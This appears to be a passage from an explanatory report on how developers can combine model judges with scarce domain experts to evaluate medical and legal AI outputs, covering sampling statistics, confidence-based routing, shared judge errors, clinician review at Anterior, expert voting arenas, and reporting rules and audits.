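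If a model judges some kinds of output well and others badly, experts can concentrate on the ones it judges badly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on which quality they were rating.

In one of Kim's examples, a model judge grades 500 outputs of each of two kinds. Its grades explain 80% of the variation in experts' grades for the first kind but only 30% for the second. The cheapest plan has experts grade 33 outputs of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. But a badly chosen split of 150 and 45 would have experts grade 195 outputs, more than twice as many as the cheapest plan.

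The developer must know each output's chance of being selected to weight it correctly. Most correction methods assume that the developer fixes the selection rule before seeing any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this restriction for rankings of models, so early results can determine which pairs of models people compare next.

### Choosing a sample that reveals the judge's reliability

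Sometimes a developer wants to know how reliable a judge is before deciding whether to use it. A small random sample can mislead, since ten outputs may happen to include several that are unusually easy or hard to grade. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to find a more typical sample:

1. The judge and several other models score every output.
2. The developer measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models across the whole set.
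3. A program draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which that agreement is closest to its value for the whole set.
4. Experts score only that subset, and the developer measures how closely the judge agrees with them.

The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how the judge agrees with other models, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical text. They had human scores for 300 items in each set, so they could compare each estimate with the true value.

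With five to 50 human scores, the method's average error was 18.7% smaller than that of random selection, and it needed about a third fewer scores to be equally accurate. In one medical example, it needed 25 expert scores instead of 50. That saves about $1,040 if each score takes five minutes and the expert earns $500 an hour, or about $210 at $100 an hour.

A developer who draws only one sample can rely less on this advantage. When results were averaged over 40 trials, the method beat random selection in 84% of the comparisons, but in individual trials it won only 54% of the time. Its advantage also shrank as the sample grew, and with 50 scores the two methods won about equally often.

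Metric Match estimates how well the judge's scores follow the experts', not how many answers are good enough. A judge could rank every answer in the right order and still give scores that are far too high. To correct a pass rate, the developer would still want an ordinary random sample for experts to check.

### Sending experts the cases where the judge is unsure

Another option is to have the judge decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to an expert. The developer can identify doubtful cases by having the judge rate its confidence, running it several times to see whether its verdict changes, or checking where several judges disagree. Unlike the correction formula, this method corrects individual verdicts as well as the average.

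Having experts check the answers where a model judge has low confidence works only if its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 answers and is wrong about 30% of those, but is also wrong about 5% of the other 9,000. The experts correct 300 errors, and 450 remain in the answers they don't check.

The developer can estimate how many errors remain by having experts grade a random 2% of the confident cases as well. Among those 180 answers, they would find about nine errors, each representing 50 in the full set. The estimate would be rough, since nine errors in the sample are consistent with about 200 to 850 overall. But it would require only 180 extra grades and would show whether the judge's confidence can be trusted.

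If model judges discuss a case before developers decide whether to send it to an expert, their agreement may hide the need for one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* tested groups of three models that saw each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy improved, and after two rounds the models disagreed on fewer than ten cases. But they could agree on a wrong answer, and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer whether it was right or wrong. The models' first, independent verdicts are probably a better guide to which cases need an expert than their verdicts after discussion.

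Physicians disagree more often about borderline answers, so the doubtful cases may also need two or three experts each, which would reduce the saving.

### Errors that the judge and the model share

The main objection to model judges is that they may have the same gaps in knowledge as the models they judge. If both learned an outdated drug dose from similar training data, the judge could mark an answer recommending that dose as correct. Li and colleagues call this shared ignorance and expect it to be worst for rare diseases and for patients who seldom appear in the English-language hospital records that dominate medical training data.

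A review of 49 healthcare studies found that 36 used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, but only two tested whether a judge favoured its own model or family. This matters for ClinConsensus, where the main judge was GPT-5.1 and the top-ranked model was GPT-5.2. The ranking may be right, but readers would have more confidence in it if the judge had come from another company.

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that this rises to about 11% if the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.6. They chose 0.6 partly because other researchers had found that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong. That agreement rate isn't a correlation, so the 11% is only an illustration. Li and colleagues recommend choosing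 judges from different companies, which should make shared errors less common but can't remove them if the companies train on much of the same text.

Having experts grade a random calibration sample addresses much of the objection. An expert who knows the new dose will fail the outdated answer, and the difference between the expert's grade and the judge's will lower the corrected score. Errors that the judge shares with the tested model don't bias the result, but they make the judge less useful, so the developer needs more expert grades.

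Methods that use models to choose which answers experts see offer less protection. If all the models in Metric Match accept the old dose, their agreement won't show that those answers need attention. A judge model that is confident about the old dose won't send the answer to an expert either.

Even a random sample of 500 answers has about a 61% chance of missing a particular mistake that appears in one answer in 1,000. The experts may also have learned the old dose, in which case the correction will move the score towards their mistake. And the correction changes only the average, so it can't show which answers outside the sample are dangerous.

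### More checking where mistakes do more harm

Li and colleagues propose that the amount of expert checking should depend on how much harm a judging error could do. Their framework, MedJUDGE, has three levels:

| Clinical risk | Example | Experts who check the judge | Maximum error rate for the whole judging system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Research or teaching | A panel at one site with relevant knowledge | 30% |
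| Moderate | Checking summaries of records that a clinician will verify | Certified specialists from several sites | 10% |
| High | Triage or medication alerts | Subspecialists from several institutions, with the results repeated at another site | 5% |

At each level, the developer would add experts until one more changed the measured agreement by less than 0.05. Before involving any experts, the developer would run cheap tests, such as checking that the judge's scores stay the same when the answers appear in a different order. After release, the developer would need to recalibrate judges every three months in moderate-risk uses and monitor them continuously in high-risk uses.

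The principle is sensible, but nobody has tested the framework. Li and colleagues describe it as conceptual and its requirements as hypotheses, and none of the 49 studies they reviewed involved a high-risk use. Some of the framework's limits also have a weak basis. The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where the best macro-F1 between physicians was 0.73. Li and colleagues treat this as a disagreement rate of about 27%, but subtracting macro-F1 from 1 doesn't give a disagreement rate.

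The framework also covers who should check a judge in more detail than how many outputs they should read. The tuned formula can help set that number. With a 70% pass rate and an 85% judge, a margin of ±5 points requires about 190 expert grades, while ±2 points requires about 1,180. A developer could accept the wider margin for a teaching tool and pay for the narrower one for a triage tool.

For the riskiest uses, though, even a very precise pass rate may be the wrong target, because one dangerous dose in 1,000 answers barely changes it. A developer might do better to have a pharmacist read every answer that recommends changing a dose, even when the judging model assigns it a high confidence score.

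## What arrangements could make expert review routine?

Having a pharmacist review every answer that changes a dose works only if a pharmacist is available when those answers appear and someone is required to act on the findings. Cheaper grading doesn't ensure either condition. A few companies, hospitals and research groups have tried to arrange them, but hardly any have published what it cost.

### A staff expert who owns quality

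Anterior, a New York company, sells AI to US health insurers. Its system, Florence, checks whether a treatment a doctor has requested meets the insurer's conditions. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) describes how the company uses its clinicians. Lovejoy, a doctor who became an AI engineer, was Anterior's head of clinical AI.

In one case, a doctor recommended keyhole surgery on a 78-year-old woman's knee. Florence had to establish whether her records showed at least six weeks of unsuccessful conservative therapy (usually treatment short of surgery). A note that physiotherapy began eight weeks ago doesn't show that she continued it. If the pain eased but didn't disappear, it also isn't obvious whether the therapy failed. Someone has to decide what the system may infer, and insurers may want different answers.

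Anterior's clinicians review real cases on a screen that shows Florence's reasoning beside the patient's record. They mark each decision right or wrong, label the type of mistake, and can add knowledge the system lacked. A product manager with clinical training works out which type of mistake causes the most wrongly approved requests, then gives engineers a set of cases where it happened. The same manager decides whether to release the engineers' fix. Engineers can rerun the failed cases on every later version.

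Over eight weeks with one customer, Florence's F1, a score that drops for both false alarms and misses, rose from 95.73% to 99.24%, closing about four-fifths of the gap to a perfect score. But Lovejoy is describing his own company's product, and he doesn't give the number of cases or the cost, or compare the result with that of a team that worked differently. If the test included cases that clinicians had already corrected, the score would be too high.

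At $100 an hour, an expert who works 1,800 hours a year would cost roughly $180,000, slightly less than it costs to grade one model once on GDPval. A company with large customers may be able to afford that, but one person can't do all the reading. Lovejoy gives the example of sending engineers a set of 100 cases from the past week with the same type of mistake. If Florence got one case in twenty wrong and a third of its mistakes were of that type, clinicians reading at random would have to read about 6,000 cases to find 100. At two minutes each, that would take five people working full-time that week.

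jxnl.co's *Domain Experts*, an account of a session with Lovejoy, describes a healthcare product for which people could review only about 5% of outputs. A model judge scored its confidence in each output and chose which ones people should see. People would still need to read a random sample to catch the judge's confident mistakes.

Lovejoy recommends giving one "principal domain expert" final responsibility for quality, to avoid decisions by committee. This person hires the other reviewers, monitors their work and decides which outputs they read. One person can decide quickly and consistently, but their opinion becomes the standard, even where other experts would disagree. A second expert who regularly grades some of the same cases would at least show where the first expert's view is unusual.

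Anterior's customers are insurers, and they most want to avoid approving unnecessary care, which can harm patients and costs the insurers money. A patient may worry more that the system will fail to approve a justified request. A doctor on Anterior's staff is well placed to raise this concern, but works for a company that insurers pay.

### Letting scarce experts see only what needs them

The social workers at the San Francisco hospital had far too little time for a role like that, so Kothari and colleagues arranged the work in three tiers, with the social workers at the top.

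The data scientists wrote the first instructions for each of the 15 kinds of information in the summary, then improved them using documents the hospital already had, including training material for new social workers and phrases from old notes. The clinicians and researchers who had joined the team then annotated a small set of notes using the same instructions as the model. Wherever they disagreed with the model or each other, the instructions were probably unclear. The social workers reviewed the definitions that still caused confusion and annotated a few notes that everyone else had found too difficult.

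To track progress, a model judge checked what each version of the instructions extracted from 1,216 notes about 99 patients:

| Version of the instructions | Extractions the judge accepted |
|---|---|
| Data scientists' first draft | 77% |
| With the training material for new social workers | 88% |
| With feedback from the clinicians and researchers | 91% |
| With examples from old social work notes | 95% |

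Existing documents account for 15 of the 18 percentage points, which is encouraging for teams whose experts are busy. The split is approximate, because a different order might have given different gains. Some of the training material was also out of date, and correcting it took feedback from the social workers.

The later check by hand showed that the judge was too lenient about some kinds of information. Four annotators, none of them a social worker, checked 85 notes. Overall, the tool agreed with them 89% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other, although only about a tenth of the notes had more than one annotator.

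Kothari and colleagues did not measure how many expert-hours the tiers saved. They don't report how much reading time the tool saved either, though the social workers thought the tool was very likely to speed up their work. The best evidence for the scheme is that the team finished a working prototype after several more conventional approaches had failed.

The tool also leaves some of the checking to the social workers, the real experts, as part of their normal work. A green mark means that people have validated that kind of information, and an orange mark means that the social worker should check it against a quotation from the patient's record. This is sensible if they have time to read the quotations, but these social workers were already short of time.

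### A panel that several developers could share

A small company that can't hire a clinician or find a hospital to work with could use a panel that follows a published protocol, such as the one in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025). Doctors wrote 500 new medical cases, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and at least two other physicians reviewed each case. Three doctors then compared models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness separately, and could choose "neutral" or "none".

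The doctors preferred a small medical model to GPT-4o for the accuracy of its summaries 47% of the time, and preferred GPT-4o 25% of the time. John Snow Labs made the medical model and ran the study. One part of the paper calls the doctors employees, and another calls them outside contractors. Hiding the models' names reduces the risk of bias, but Kocaman and colleagues themselves suggest that future studies use fully independent teams.

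The doctors often disagreed about accuracy. In the comparison with GPT-4o, the reliability of one doctor's judgement was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on how it was calculated. Even at 0.14, a study would need to average the judgements of about 24 doctors to reach a reliability of 0.8, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. Yet when the doctors repeated their judgements two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 83% of the time. So they seem to have had fairly stable opinions that differed from their colleagues', and more careful grading wouldn't resolve those differences. They also judged cases outside their own specialties, which may explain some of the disagreement.

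This is a serious weakness if a developer wants to know whether one answer is accurate, but it matters less when choosing between two models over hundreds of cases.

Kocaman and colleagues call the cost substantial but don't give a figure. If each case takes three hours to write and review, the average for PLawBench, and doctors earn $100 an hour, the 500 cases would cost $150,000. Having three doctors each compare two answers to every case would add about 53 hours of work, or $5,300, if each comparison took 127 seconds, as it did for physicians in the OpenEvidence study. If five developers split the cost of the cases and each paid for its own comparisons, each would pay about $35,000 instead of $155,000.

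Nearly all the saving comes from sharing the cases, so developers could keep separate graders if they didn't want rivals' reviewers to see an unreleased model. Someone would still have to keep the cases secret and replace them as medicine changes. Published costs and results are hard to find for panels that competing developers actually share.

### Sites where professionals compare answers

Professionals may also review answers for free if they get something useful in return. On MedArena, clinicians ask their own medical questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the better one. Between early March and 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *MedArena*). The site checks US clinicians' credentials through their national provider number or Doximity, a professional network. It asks clinicians elsewhere for credentials but doesn't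 verify them.

The main advantage is that the questions are real. Only about a third were about the kind of medical knowledge that exams test, and the rest were about matters such as treatment, diagnosis or explaining a condition to a patient. Clinicians spent an average of two and a half minutes on each vote, although half of the votes took 55 seconds or less. Voting took about 65 hours in total, which would have cost about $6,500 at $100 an hour.

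But 65 hours is too little to evaluate 12 models quickly. If the site showed all the models equally often, about 196 votes a month would give each one roughly 33 comparisons. Estimating a new model's win rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 comparisons, or nearly a year at that rate. Including the new model in every comparison would cut this to two months, but that is still about as long as the gap between recent Claude Opus releases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few votes to report on some of the newest models.

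A vote also records a preference, so a persuasive wrong answer can win. Among the 153 votes with a written reason, about a third mentioned depth and detail and only about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some of the reasons are still valuable. One clinician noticed that a model had cited a nonexistent reference, and a developer could turn that observation into a test.

SciArena does the same for questions about scientific literature, on a larger scale. It had collected 20,832 votes on 47 models by 11 January 2026 (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It started with 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. When a second researcher from a similar field judged the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who repeated their own judgements after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time.

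Newer models again had fewer votes, with about 200 for GPT-5.1 and about 2,000 for the older GPT-4.1. The site is also open to the public. It screens out suspicious voting patterns, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe any check of later voters' qualifications. Three of the researchers reviewed 150 public votes and couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 12 wrong and 23 debatable.

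General comparison sites now offer professional rankings too, but "professional" can describe the question or the voter. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models on prompts associated with particular occupations, but its voters may not work in those occupations. It has also announced an expansion of BiomedArena, a biomedical track. Scale AI's *showdown insights* covers 108,176 side-by-side comparisons and takes users' professions from their résumés. By the company's own classification, 61% of medical professionals' questions in their field were highly difficult, as were 51% of legal professionals' questions in theirs. Such sites are therefore a good source of hard questions, even where their votes are a poor substitute for an expert panel.

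### What rules and contracts require

Each of these arrangements depends on a developer or a volunteer choosing to take part. Rules can make outside scrutiny compulsory, but few of them ask for domain experts:

| Rule or arrangement | Does it require a domain expert? |
|---|---|
| STREAM reporting standard | No, but developers must describe any experts they used |
| US medical device rules | Not directly, though a maker may need clinical evidence |
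| English clinical safety standards | Yes, a senior registered clinician |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Only an independent auditor |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | No, they are specialists in testing AI |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a developer that uses human graders must give their qualifications and any institutional affiliation. For full credit, it must also say how many there were and how it recruited them. Similar rules apply to experts whose scores are compared with the model's. A developer that uses a model as a grader must disclose whether it compared that model's grades with people's. If it didn't, it can still get full credit by explaining why.

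So a developer could fully comply with the standard without consulting a biologist. The standard also doesn't require developers to report how long graders spent, which would often be more informative than the number of graders. Still, following it takes little work, since many of its criteria can be met in a few sentences. A version for medical or legal products could keep the same questions and add one about how many hours experts spent.

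Missing information can change how readers understand a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the STREAM standard with three company reports published before it existed. One of them, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they aren't neutral about its value.

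Medical device oversight could go further, but it doesn't cover every medical use of a language model. US law looks mainly at what the maker intends a product to do, so a product sold to diagnose a disease can still be a device. Wu and colleagues generalize too far when they write that recent US guidance suggests language models are not medical devices and may face lighter regulation. Even for a product regulated as a device, gathering clinical evidence for approval is different from having a doctor review every new version. The English standards come closer to routine review, because the Clinical Safety Officer must sign off each release.

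The audits in Illinois have a different purpose. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, from 2028. An auditor can be independent without knowing any medicine or law. The requirement also probably won't cover most small firms that build a medical scribe or legal chatbot on top of one of these models.

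The outside evaluators who began working inside the leading laboratories in late 2026 are not doctors or lawyers. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, while OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's staff are domain experts when they study how much AI speeds up AI research, but they would need to bring in a pharmacist for a question about drug doses. This arrangement might work well, since the evaluators already have the access that an outside pharmacist would struggle to get.

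Buyers can set their own requirements without waiting for a law. Supply Ontario could have set a minimum accuracy score for its scribes, and a hospital can require one in its contract. The hospital could also require regular reports on a random sample that clinicians have graded. Lovejoy already advises companies to report performance to customers every two weeks or every month, according to jxnl.co. Several hospitals using the same product could share the cost of grading.

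### Terms for experts, and the risk of token review

Reluctant experts may be more willing to take part if they know what will happen to their work. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking for separate consent to each use, and SciArena shows why this would help. It counts a public vote only if the voter accepts the terms of use, including data collection. Zhao and colleagues used votes to rank models, then to build a test of models that act as judges. They also published the data, which they say can help developers build better models. A researcher might be happy to help with the ranking but not with training a commercial product. Separate tick-boxes would cost almost nothing, although a developer would then have to track which uses each voter had agreed to.

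Crediting experts also costs little, but it can conflict with privacy. According to a presentation from Stanford, MedArena anonymises its usage data and stores no personal information, so it is hard to thank anyone by name. STREAM lets developers leave out details that would identify individual graders. Experts could choose whether to be named. A share of future income would be a stronger incentive, but it is hard to calculate how much one doctor's criteria contributed to a product.

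Giving experts a say in release decisions is a bigger concession for developers, because it can delay a launch. At Anterior, the product manager with clinical expertise approves changes before they go live. A company that won't give an outside expert a veto could still promise to answer serious objections in writing before release. STREAM includes a weaker version of this, a request that developers describe notable disagreements about what their results mean. None of these sources measures whether better terms attract more experts or produce safer products.

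Formal requirements can also produce token review. If a rule requires only that a physician review a scribe's notes, a company can pay one physician to glance at ten. If 2% of the notes contain a dangerous error, there is about an 82% chance that none of those ten does, so even a careful physician would probably find nothing wrong. With 150 notes, the chance falls to about 5%. Reading 150 notes at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours and cost $1,250, so a rule requiring a sample of that size would not be expensive to follow.

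McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent "superficial compliance" by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. That makes an empty answer easier to spot, but a reviewer can still sign off on 150 notes without reading them properly. A buyer or regulator could test for this by hiding a few notes with known errors in the sample and asking how many the reviewer caught. The company would have to keep the planted errors out of real patients' records, and an expert would have to write new ones regularly so reviewers didn't learn to recognise them.
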